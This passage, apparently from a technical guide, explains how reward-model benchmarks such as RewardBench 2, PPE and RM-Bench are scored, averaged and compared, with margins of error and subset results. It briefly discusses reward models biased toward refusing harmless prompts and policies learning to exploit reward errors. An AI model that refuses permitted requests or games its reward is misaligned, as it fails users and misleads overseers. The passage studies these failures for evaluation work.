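### One rejected answer or three

Suppose each item has one chosen answer and three rejected ones. The tester can count the share of single comparisons that the chosen answer wins (pairwise accuracy), or give a point only when it beats all three (best-of-four accuracy). Here are invented results for two reward models on four items:

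| Reward model | Comparisons won on each item | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 10/12 = 83% | 2/4 = 50% |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 10/12 = 83% | 3/4 = 75% |

Both models lose two comparisons. B loses both on the same item, so they cost it only one point.

If a reward model wins each comparison 90% of the time, and the three results are independent, its best-of-four accuracy is

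$$0.9^3=0.729$$

or 72.9%. In practice the results aren't independent, because all three comparisons involve the same chosen answer. If the model scores that answer too low, it will probably lose more than one of them. With a 90% win rate, best-of-four accuracy can be as low as 70%, if no item has more than one loss, or as high as 90%, if the losses always come three at a time.

Guessing scores 50% on pairs but only 25% on sets of four, so an accuracy of 40% is worse than guessing on pairs and clearly better than guessing on sets of four. Rescaling scores so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 100 corrects for chance but doesn't make the formats comparable. On that scale, the model in the example gets 80 for its pairs and 64 for its sets of four.

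On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues report 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly from best-of-four items, while Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, report 90.1% for the same model on pairs. *R-Align* also reports 87.9% for Qwen3-14B, a general language model. That score can't be compared directly with the top score in Malik and colleagues' table, 84.1%, because the two measure different things. The studies also used different judge prompts and averaged differently, so no formula can convert one score into the other.

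When an LLM judge rates answers separately, the correct answer can tie with others for the top rating. Malik and colleagues give half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. A judge that rates all four answers 7 out of 10 therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing, rather than the 0% it would score if ties counted as wrong.

### Questions with several right answers

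"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, so it doesn't fit the best-of-four format. RewardBench 2 has 102 prompts like this in a subset called Ties, which tests two conditions:

1. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.
2. The gap between the right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right answers.

Taking the gap as the lowest right score minus the highest wrong score, the second condition is

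$$\min(\text{right})-\max(\text{wrong})>\max(\text{right})-\min(\text{right})$$

The scores below are invented:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (right) | 5.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Green (right) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Indigo (right) | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Pink (wrong) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap | 2.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Spread | 0.5 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

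Model A meets both conditions, Model B meets only the first, and Model C meets neither because it scores pink above indigo. In RLHF, Model B would give a policy 0.6 more points for changing "pink" to "indigo" and 3.4 more for changing "indigo" to "red". The policy would have a stronger incentive to repeat the colour that the reward model scores highest than to answer correctly. Malik and colleagues included the second condition to detect this.

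The test works for reward models with different scales, because doubling every score doubles both the gap and the spread. The final Ties score is a weighted combination of the two conditions, but the paper doesn't give the weights. According to a copy of the benchmark software's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, LLM judges rate the answers one at a time because some prompts have more than 20.

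Guessing almost never succeeds on this subset. With seven right and 13 wrong answers, random scores would rank all seven right answers above the wrong ones once in 77,520 attempts. Random guessing would therefore score about 21% on the whole benchmark, the average of 25% on five subsets and nearly zero on this one.

### Best-of-K curves

Pairs and sets of four don't show what happens when a reward model chooses from many answers. PPE measures this with its 32 automatically checked answers per prompt. For each number K from 1 to 32, Frick and colleagues calculate how often the reward model's favourite among K randomly drawn answers is right:

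$$\text{score}(K)=\mathbb{E}_{S_K}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{s\in S_K} r(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $S_K$ is the random draw, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $g$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A small example has six answers. From highest to lowest reward, they are wrong, right, right, right, wrong and wrong. At K=2 there are 15 possible draws. Five include the top-ranked wrong answer, so the reward model picks it. One more contains only the two wrong answers at the bottom. The other nine lead to a right answer, which gives 9/15, or 60%. The full curve is:

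| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right picks | 50% | 60% | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |

The curve's maximum is 60%, and its end score, at the largest K, is 0%. The curve falls because a larger draw is more likely to include the wrong answer that the reward model scores highest. A falling curve is a sign of over-optimisation, in which sampling more answers makes the chosen one worse. At K=1 the answer is picked at random, so if the curve ends below its starting point, the user would do better to pick at random than to use the reward model at the largest K.

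On PPE's programming problems, the curves of many reward models fall. The scorer that always picks the longest answer shows a similar drop across all five tests. With answers from GPT-4o mini, its maximum is 55.4% and its end score is 42.5%. For the much better Athene-RM-70B, with answers from Gemma 2 9B, the figures are 70.2% and 68.1%. The maximum cannot be lower than the end score, so a gap as small as Athene's may be noise. The end score is the better guide for someone planning to sample about 32 answers, since reaching the maximum requires finding the best K in advance.

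PPE also reports the share of draws in which the reward model picks a wrong answer although a right one is available, averaged over all values of K. For each draw, it squares the difference between the correctness of the model's pick and that of the best available answer. Correctness is either 0 or 1, so the result is 1 when the model misses a right answer and 0 otherwise.

### The area under the ROC curve

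A reward model can also act as a classifier that accepts every answer scoring above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off lets in more right answers but more wrong ones too. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the cut-off varies. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. This area is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

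The six-answer example has nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer scores higher in six of them, so the area is 67% even though the end score is 0%. A single wrong answer with the top score has little effect on the area, but it is selected in every best-of-N choice that includes it.

Before calculating the area, Frick and colleagues rescale the scores for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Rescaling can't change the order within a prompt, so it matters only when answers from different prompts are pooled. Pooling can lower the score of a reward model that ranks the answers to every prompt perfectly. Suppose the first prompt has two right answers, with rescaled scores of 1 and 0.75, and a wrong answer with 0. The second has a right answer with 1 and two wrong answers, with 0.98 and 0. The answers to each prompt are in perfect order, but when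 they are pooled, one of the nine pairs of right and wrong answers is out of order (0.75 against 0.98), so the area is 8/9, or 89%.

### Averaging the subsets

An average can hide a serious weakness. InternLM2-7B-Reward's area under the curve averages an unremarkable 60.2% over all five PPE tests, but it is 71.8% on the maths problems and only 46.4% on the programming problems, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

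The weights can also change which model wins. RewardBench 2 averages its six subsets equally, so each of the 102 Ties prompts counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 prompts in Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic. The table compares this with an average in which every item counts the same, calculated from Malik and colleagues' subset scores:

| Reward model | Every subset counts equally | Every item counts equally |
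|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 80.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 84.4% |

Gemini leads the Qwen-based model by 1.1 points under the official weights and trails it by 4.0 points when all items count equally. Gemini does better on the small subsets for maths and precise instruction following, and worse on the large Focus subset.

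Weighting subsets equally stops the largest one from dominating the score, but it gives small, noisy subsets more influence than weighting by size would. The best weights depend on the use, so a developer who knows that 80% of their users' requests are about code should weight the subsets to match.

The original RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, uses both approaches. It weights most sections by item but averages the four older preference datasets equally, because one has 9,000 pairs and another only 221.

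Missing results can distort such an average. The LLM judge prometheus-8x7b-v2.0 has no score for the older datasets, so its overall score of 75.3% is the average of the other four sections. That puts it above Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO, whose 74.8% includes a score of 55.5% on the older datasets, counted at half weight. On the other four sections alone, Nous-Hermes averages 77.2%.

### The margin of error

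A benchmark's items are a sample of all the items its developers could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.3% on the 160 precise-instruction items in RewardBench 2. Its margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.663\times 0.337}{160}}\approx 0.073$$

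or 7.3 points, so its true accuracy on such items could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 74%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it would take 640 items.

Malik and colleagues' table of results doesn't include margins of error, but the same formula can be used to estimate them for the other subsets. The estimate for Ties is only approximate because it treats the score as plain accuracy.

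| Subset | Items | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6% | ±3.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3% | ±7.3 |
| Maths | 183 | 77.6% | ±6.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7% | ±1.7 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4% | ±1.1 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2% | ±7.6 |

For the average of the six subsets, the errors partly cancel out:

$$\frac{1.96}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{6}\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n_j}}\approx 0.021$$

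The model's overall score is therefore 84.1%, plus or minus 2.1 points. The three smallest subsets hold less than a quarter of the items but account for about 91% of the variance. If every item counted equally, the margin would be about 1.4 points.

The formula for the margin of error is unreliable when a score is close to 0% or 100%. One RewardBench subset has only 28 pairs, and a reward model that gets them all right would have a margin of zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get all 28 right about one time in 20.

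The formula also assumes that the items are independent. PPE draws five pairs from each of its 2,555 prompts, which makes 12,775 pairs, but a reward model that handles a prompt badly may get all five wrong. For a model with 69% accuracy, the formula gives a margin of 0.8 points if the sample size is the number of pairs and 1.8 points if it is the number of prompts. The true margin is probably between the two.

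The bootstrap handles this problem and also works for best-of-K scores and ROC areas. The tester draws prompts at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the benchmark. The tester keeps all of each prompt's answers and verdicts with it and recalculates the score. After repeating this a few thousand times, the tester reports the range of the middle 95% of the scores.

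None of these margins accounts for wrong labels or a judge's variation from run to run. A larger benchmark with the same rate of labelling errors would have a narrower margin, but the errors would still bias its score by the same amount.

### Comparing two reward models

The runner-up in Malik and colleagues' table, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, scored 82.1%, 2.0 points behind the leader. Its margin is also about 2.1 points. If the two models had been tested on separate items, the margin on the difference would be

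$$\sqrt{2.1^2+2.1^2}\approx 3.0$$

so the lead could easily be luck. But both models saw the same items, and this calculation ignores that. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. A paired test uses only the items on which they differ.

Here is an invented example with 160 items, in which model A gets 106 right (66.3%) and model B gets 94 right (58.8%):

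| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 85 | 21 |
| **A wrong** | 9 | 45 |

The models differ on 30 items, and A wins 21 of them. If they were equally good, each of the 30 would be like a coin flip. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9, in either direction, is about 4%. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

The margin on the difference tells the same story. With $b=21$ items that only A got right and $c=9$ that only B got right, it is

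$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{1.96}{160}\sqrt{30-\frac{144}{160}}\approx 0.066$$

A therefore leads by 7.5 points, plus or minus 6.6. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate items would give a margin of 10.6 points, too wide to detect the difference.

This test requires each model's result on every item, because the same two totals can come from different splits. Suppose A still gets 106 right and B 94, but they differ on 90 items, with A right on 51 and B on 39. A split at least that uneven would happen about 25% of the time between equally good models. Lambert and colleagues released their scores for individual answers, which makes paired tests possible. Without such data for the top two models on RewardBench 2, it remains unclear whether the 2.0-point lead reflects a real difference.

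When the score is an average over subsets, the tester can bootstrap the difference between two models' scores by resampling items within each subset, keeping both models' verdicts on each item together, and recalculating the difference each time.

Malik and colleagues' main table lists 21 models, which makes 210 possible pairwise comparisons. If all 21 were equally good, testing each pair with a 5% error rate would still produce about ten "significant" differences. The top model has also probably had some luck, so its score will tend to fall on new items. To confirm a winner, a tester should choose the two models first and then compare them on new items.

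### What a report must state

Details that often go unreported, such as the judging prompt, can change a score by more than sampling error does. On PPE's automatically checked pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68% with one judging prompt and 59% with another. On the maths pairs, the gap was 23 points. Reporting the better score from two prompts, as Malik and colleagues do for judges, also raises scores slightly, because the higher score is more likely to have been raised by chance.

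Scalar models can also be hard to score. According to Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, many public reward models output more than one number, and some need custom code to turn these into a score. Even careful work can leave small discrepancies. Two tables in the RewardBench 2 paper list the same 17 reward models, but the overall scores differ between the tables by up to 0.6 points.

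A report should therefore state:

- the exact version of the reward model and, for a scalar model, which output serves as the score and how the software shortens long answers
- the version of the benchmark and the number of items in each subset
- the number of answers per item, the chance level and the credit for ties
- for an LLM judge, the full prompt, the judgement format, the temperature, the number of runs and every prompt the tester tried
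- how many verdicts are missing and how they count, since a provider's safety filter may block some requests
- the score on every subset and the weights behind the average
- the margin of error, and whether it treats prompts or pairs as the independent units
- for any claim that one model beats another, the number of items that only the first got right and the number that only the second did
- where readers can download the score or verdict for each item

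## Reading the results for chat, reasoning and safety

A score of 80% means something different for each kind of task. On a chat item, a reward model may have to detect one false sentence in a well-written answer. On a maths item, it has to distinguish a correct solution from an incorrect one, which can be as hard as solving the problem. On a safety item, it has to score either a refusal or a helpful answer higher, depending on which one the benchmark's developers think a policy model should give.

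### The six subsets of RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a good main case because its developers made and checked each of its six subsets differently:

| Subset | Prompts | Source of the answers | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary answers, plus answers from models told to make subtle mistakes | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Answers to a prompt with an added rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program tests the rule, and people check that obeying it didn't spoil the answer |
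| Maths | 183 | Several models, five solutions each | A majority vote sets the right answer, a small language model grades the solutions, and people verify every item |
| Safety | 450 | Refusals and compliant answers, some from models tricked into complying | GPT-4o applies written standards, and people verify every item |
| Focus | 495 | One ordinary answer and three answers to altered versions of the prompt | The developers checked the method, not every item |
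| Ties | 102 | Questions with many right answers, written by the developers with help from AI models | People verify the answers |

The next table summarises the scores of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list in their paper. It also includes newer scores from June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge, first with plain instructions and then with a written guide for each subset. A language model drafted each guide from 100 labelled items in that subset, and the scores come from the remaining items. The study left out Ties.

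| Subset | Median of 21 models | Range | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 76.2% | 67.4–87.2% | 69.1% | 84.4% |
| Precise instruction following | 45.0% | 35.0–66.3% | 45.0% | 76.1% |
| Maths | 70.5% | 61.7–89.8% | 70.7% | 84.7% |
| Safety | 92.2% | 88.1–96.9% | 68.0% | 96.4% |
| Focus | 94.2% | 80.5–98.4% | 88.6% | 92.3% |
| Ties | 81.1% | 67.2–90.6% | – | – |

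With the guides, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averages 86.8% on five subsets. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's top scorer, averages 84.7% on the same five, so the two are roughly level. The 76.1% score for precise instructions is based on 60 items and has a margin of error of about 11 points. Yue and colleagues report 89.89% for another judge on that subset, but the average in the same row implies it should be 58.89%.

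A recently published table can contain older scores. *Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, lists no RewardBench 2 score above 78.2%, but many of its figures come from a 2025 paper.

### Chat: facts, topics and exact instructions

In Factuality, the reward model has to pick the answer that has no mistakes. One item asks about the differences between Test and one-day cricket. A rejected answer covers the right topics in a sensible order, but it invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. A reward model that judges mainly by structure and tone will miss this error.

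Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with mistakes that models made naturally than with those made on request. They used both kinds because natural mistakes alone would have produced too few items. The score may therefore be somewhat higher than a reward model would get on a policy's real errors. The labelling probably also made the subset easier, because the developers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which GPT-4o and Claude disagreed, and those probably included many of the subtlest errors.

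Focus is the easiest subset for most models. One of its prompts asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected answers instead discuss the bomb's effect on international relations, its environmental damage and American public opinion. A wrong topic affects every paragraph, so it is probably easier to detect than a factual error, which may affect only one sentence.

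Such items used to be hard. Starling-RM-34B chose correctly on only 31% of similar pairs in the first RewardBench. Training data seems to explain much of the improvement. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the same language model, each on a different collection of preference pairs. The model trained on Skywork's pairs scored 93.7% on Focus and 62.9% on Factuality, while the one trained on the Tulu project's pairs scored 71.3% and 74.3%. A chat average would hide this trade-off between staying on topic and getting facts right.

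Precise instruction following is the hardest subset, partly by design. The same language model writes all four answers to a prompt, and they differ mainly in whether they obey the rule in the prompt. The answers are similar in quality, so a reward model can't do well by picking the best-written one. The rules also concern details that people rarely consider when they vote on answers, such as whether every sentence ends with an emoji. Rules about letters are especially hard because language models read text in chunks that usually contain several letters.

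Malik and colleagues dropped the strictest rules, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because following them made the answers much worse. Some doubtful labels may remain. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) searched seven benchmarks for wrong labels and found that rule-checking programs sometimes favour an answer that follows an instruction literally over one that better serves its purpose.

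### Long answers and the position of an error

Most benchmark answers are no longer than a few hundred words, but people also use language models to write reports and stories. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on longer texts. The chosen answers average 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741. Its five parts cover question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning.

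For the first four parts, GPT-4o wrote marking criteria for each prompt and scored the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen answer was better than all three rejected ones. For reasoning, the developers checked the solutions automatically. Each reasoning prompt has only one chosen and one rejected answer, so guessing scores 50% there and 25% in the other parts.

The best overall scores were close: 74.9% for the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, 74.6% for GPT-4.1 and 74.4% for Claude Opus 4. The Skywork model's total deserves some caution because its question-answering score, 87.5%, is unusually high. A larger Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 85.9% on question answering, but none of the other 20 models listed scored above 62%.

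GPT-4o came last of the 22 models, with 60.9%, although its scores had helped determine the labels. It had scored answers against written criteria when labelling, but picked the best of four directly when tested. The two procedures evidently favoured different answers, which makes the labels less certain.

Most scalar models scored around 70% on reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a generative model, reached 90.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to generative models' ability to work through a solution before judging it. But scalar models did better overall for their size.

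Huang and colleagues also planted a single factual or safety error at different points in answers of different lengths. The position of the error affected accuracy. The length of the answer mattered for generative models but had little effect on scalar ones. A developer who expects long answers can run a similar test by moving one error from the beginning to the middle and then the end, and comparing accuracy at each position.

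Some judges lost points because they didn't give a usable verdict. RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B scored 51.6% when picking the best of four, but 23.3% of its replies were invalid. Selene-1-Mini scored 57.3%, with 7.9% invalid. Counting only valid replies, RISE gets about 67% and Selene about 62%, so their order reverses. RISE may have failed to answer the harder items, which would make the 67% too high. A report should give both figures, because a developer can often fix a formatting problem more easily than poor judgement.

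### Reasoning: wrong mathematics and buggy code

A reward model should score answers to reasoning items on whether they are correct, however well they are explained. One RewardBench 2 item describes a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The rejected answers call it obtuse, and some include the claim that 80 is greater than 90. Their explanations look orderly, so the reward model has to check whether the claims are true.

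Many reward models scored above 95% on maths in the first RewardBench, but these scores may overstate how well they judge maths. Each pair contained a correct solution written by a human and a wrong one written by GPT-4. Human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, so a reward model can recognise them without checking the maths.

RewardMATH, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2024, removed this clue. According to *AceMath* (2024), each problem has one correct solution, which GPT-4 has rewritten, and nine incorrect ones from other models. Most reward models scored about 30% or lower, compared with 10% for guessing. A model that scores 30% could still win up to 92% of its pairwise comparisons, because losing one of the nine is enough to fail a problem.

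JudgeBench, also from 2024, covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. It has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions from existing tests, and one answer in each pair is objectively right. LLM judges see each pair in both orders, while reward models score the two answers separately (*JudgeBench*, 2024). A later review, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), reports that GPT-4o was often only slightly better than guessing and that reward models scored 59 to 64%. Newer reward models do better. *Diffusion Reward Models* lists 73.4% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, but its table doesn't include the frontier models of 2026, which probably score higher.

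One reason to expect higher scores from them is that how well a model solves problems strongly affects how well it judges solutions. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared eight open models' scores on a maths test with their accuracy on RewardMATH and found a correlation of 0.83. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.97. Larger models also tend to be better at most things, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of mathematical skill.

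Scalar models show a similar pattern. Malik and colleagues used the same preference pairs to train one reward model from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at maths, and others from Llama models. On the maths subset, the Qwen-based model scored 71.6%, well above the 8-billion-parameter Llama version (61.7%) and about level with the 70-billion-parameter version (69.9%).

Generative models that reason at length have an advantage in maths, but it doesn't always carry over to other tasks. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published RM-Bench results by subject:

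| Model | Type | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scalar | 61.7% | 71.4% | 49.7% | 85.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 69.5% | 54.7% | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | Generative | 54.2% | 86.4% | 65.5% | 91.3% |
| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | Generative | 71.2% | 73.4% | 64.2% | 93.9% |

JudgeLRM scored highest on maths but lowest on chat among the models that Chen and colleagues compared. Code was hard for all of these models, with a top score of 66.6%. The comparison left out the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which score much higher on RM-Bench overall.

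RewardBench 2 has no code subset, so its average is little evidence of whether a reward model can find bugs. *RM-OPD* (2026), which evaluated reward models on maths, code and safety in October 2026, took its code items from other benchmarks. It counts 2,052 code samples in RM-Bench, made up of nine comparisons for each of 228 prompts.

### Judging the final answer or each step

The benchmarks above ask for one verdict on a complete answer. A reward model can also score each step of a solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, call the first kind an outcome reward model and the second a process reward model. For a problem $p$ and a solution with steps $\tau_1,\ldots,\tau_n$, they output

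$$r=R(p,\tau_1,\ldots,\tau_n)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_i=R(p,\tau_1,\ldots,\tau_i)$$

An outcome model gives one score for the whole solution, while a process model gives a score for step $i$ that takes the earlier steps into account.

A step label can mean two things. It can record whether the step is correct, or it can estimate the chance that a solution continuing from that step will reach the right answer. To estimate this chance, developers can have a language model finish the solution many times and count the successes. Here is an invented solution to the question "What is the perimeter of a 6 by 4 rectangle?":

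| Step | Correct? | Continuations that reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The perimeter is 2 × (6 + 4) | Yes | 15 of 16 |
| 6 + 4 = 12 | No | 2 of 16 |
| 2 × 12 = 20 | No | 16 of 16, because the solution ends here |

The two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is right and an automatic check of it would accept the solution. Correctness labels would mark the second and third steps as wrong. An estimate of success would flag the second step but give the third a perfect score.

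Ranking whole solutions with a process model requires combining its step scores into a single number, and the method used can change the ranking. If every step scores 0.95, multiplying the scores gives 0.77 for a five-step solution and 0.36 for a twenty-step one, even though no step in either looks bad. Taking the lowest score gives 0.95 for both.

Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that step scores often work better than final-answer scores for choosing among solutions or guiding a search, if the step labels are reliable. In RLHF and similar training, rewards for the final answer can work better, because step scores are noisier and a policy can learn to exploit their errors. Step labels also cost more to collect. A high maths score on RewardBench 2 suggests that a reward model can pick a correct solution, but it doesn't show that the model can find the first mistake in a wrong one.

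### Safety: harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming

A policy can fail at safety by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. A benchmark therefore needs both harmful and harmless prompts, with a separate score reported for each.

The Safety section of the first RewardBench has 490 prompts that a policy should refuse and 250 that it should answer. The second group consists of harmless questions that contain alarming words. RM-Bench includes a similar question about how to kill an enemy in a video game.

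Consider a reward model that always prefers the refusal. It gets all 490 harmful prompts right and all 250 harmless ones wrong, so its accuracy is

$$\frac{490}{740}\approx 66\%$$

In RLHF, this model would reward a policy for refusing everyone, though a reader could take it for mediocre but usable. Averaging the two groups equally gives 50%, the same as guessing.

Lambert and colleagues found three patterns in real reward models. Some handled both groups well, some tended to prefer refusals, and some tended to prefer answering. The table pools their four subsets of harmful prompts and recalculates the averages:

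| Reward model | Should refuse | Should answer | All items | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers refusing | 100% | 0% | 66.2% | 50.0% |
| Always prefers answering | 0% | 100% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92.2% | 87.2% | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 86.3% | 41.6% | 71.2% | 64.0% |
| UltraRM-13b | 39.2% | 94.8% | 58.0% | 67.0% |

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat beats UltraRM-13b by 13 points when every item counts the same, but trails by 3 when the two groups have equal weight. Neither average shows that the models have opposite faults. The paper's averages differ from the recalculated ones by up to about 5 points, so they must be based on different subset weights.

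Small changes in training data can move a model from one pattern towards another. The chat models Zephyr-7b-alpha and Zephyr-7b-beta differ only in how their developers filtered the same preference dataset, yet they scored 74.3% and 61.0% on Safety.

The safety items in later benchmarks also need a check for bias toward refusal. Wang and colleagues report that 284 of RM-Bench's safety items call for a refusal and 157 call for an answer, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 64% if every item counted equally. Malik and colleagues describe each safety item in RewardBench 2 as one refusal with three compliant answers. By that description, the same reward model would score close to 100%. Anyone who relies on this subset should also test on harmless prompts that sound alarming.

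### When people disagree about refusing

Some safety labels depend on a policy choice. In RewardBench 2, the chosen answer to a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun is a refusal based on the risk of infection and scarring. Another developer might prefer an answer that explains how to do it more safely, since the main risk is to adults who choose to take it. A reward model that scores such an answer above the refusal loses a point, but this is a different mistake from scoring instructions for a serious crime above a refusal.

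To limit such disputes, Malik and colleagues started from an existing classification of requests and removed four categories: subjective matters, unclear questions, requests that treat the model as human, and requests that a text model can't carry out. People also checked every item. These steps make the labels more consistent, but the checkers applied one set of standards.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores suggest how much those standards matter. It scored 68.0% on Safety with plain instructions and 96.4% with the guide. The model could presumably already recognise a refusal, so the guide probably helped by specifying when the developers wanted one. When the model instead wrote its own criteria for each prompt, its score fell to 60.9%. If a prompt asks for instructions, criteria based on it may reward complete instructions even when the response labelled as better is a refusal.

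Annotators may disagree on only a minority of safety items. *Diffusion Reward Models* found that in MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judge each pair of answers, annotators fully agreed on harmlessness for 87% of examples. On overall preference, some annotators favored opposite answers in 46% of examples. The 87% may include many pairs in which neither answer is harmful, so agreement could be lower on borderline prompts.

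A benchmark developer can ask several people to label each safety prompt without seeing the answers, and report contested prompts separately. If a reward model has to enforce a particular company's rules, the developer should base the labels on those rules and publish the rules. A low score then means the model doesn't apply the rules, even if the reader disagrees with them.

### What a high average can conceal

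A scalar model and an LLM judge can have the same average score but different strengths. On RewardBench 2, the scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Claude Opus 4 both average 76.5%. Claude leads by 8.6 points on Factuality and 5.0 on maths, while INF-ORM leads by 6.9 on Safety and 4.1 on Focus. On these scores, Claude would suit a tutoring app better, and INF-ORM would suit a content filter better.

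Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are even more uneven. It ranks first on maths among the 21 models in the paper's table, but last on Safety and Focus. The provider's filters may have lowered its Safety score.

Land and Bikel compared 114 models, including six dedicated reward models, and found a similar division across benchmarks. Relative to their own averages, the reward models did better on preference benchmarks and worse on multiple-choice maths. Size may explain part of this, since dedicated reward models are often smaller than the best general models.

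A reward model with a good average on one benchmark may also score poorly on another. In the results Chen and colleagues collected, SteerLM-RM-70B scored 92.8% on RewardBench's Safety section but 51.2% on RM-Bench's.

A reward model's verdicts can improve while its reasons for them get worse. When Chen and colleagues trained a generative model with rewards only for its final verdict, its verdict accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on individual criteria, such as which answer was more complete, fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. When they also rewarded correct judgements on each criterion and guided the choice of criteria, verdict accuracy rose to 76.7% and criterion accuracy to 65.8%. An LLM judge helped to calculate criterion accuracy, so those figures are less certain than the verdict scores.

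Finally, a model can gain points by agreeing with wrong labels. To find such labels, Land and Bikel used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It describes the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ agrees with an item's label as

$$P=c+(d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, $c$ is the probability that a very weak model agrees with the label, and $d$ is the same probability for a very strong one. The researchers fitted each item twice, once with $d=1$ and once with $d=0$. If $d=0$ fits better, stronger models are more likely to reject the label, which suggests that the label is wrong. GPT-5.4, weighing the judgements of several strong models, classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabelled.

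Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that this method detected, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items, and 81% of those were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, which is 3.7% of the total. If RewardBench 2 had the same share of such items, an extra 40 points of agreement on them would add roughly 1.5 points to the model's score, compared with its 2.0-point lead over the runner-up.

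## Testing whether the verdict survives rewording

A benchmark presents each answer in one wording. A reward model can get an item right because of an accidental feature of that wording, such as the way correct answers happen to end, and its score will then overstate its accuracy wherever that feature is absent. A stability test checks for this by rewording the items without changing which answer is better, then running the reward model again.

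### The procedure

1. Take labelled items and choose a change that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as adding typos or paraphrasing the text.
2. Make the change to both answers, and to the prompt if necessary.
3. Have people read a sample, and discard items on which the rejected answer may now be the better one.
4. Score the changed items with the same reward model and settings.
5. Calculate ranking accuracy before and after on exactly the same items. The difference is the drop.

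The drop in accuracy is a net figure, so it can be small even when many verdicts change. Suppose a reward model gets 90 of 100 items right. After rewording, it gets 12 of those wrong but gets 5 of the other 10 right. Accuracy falls by 7 points, to 83%, but 17 verdicts have changed. A report should give both numbers. LLM judges also change some verdicts when the same items are rerun without rewording, so the tester needs to measure that rate as a baseline.

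### Why the test compares rankings

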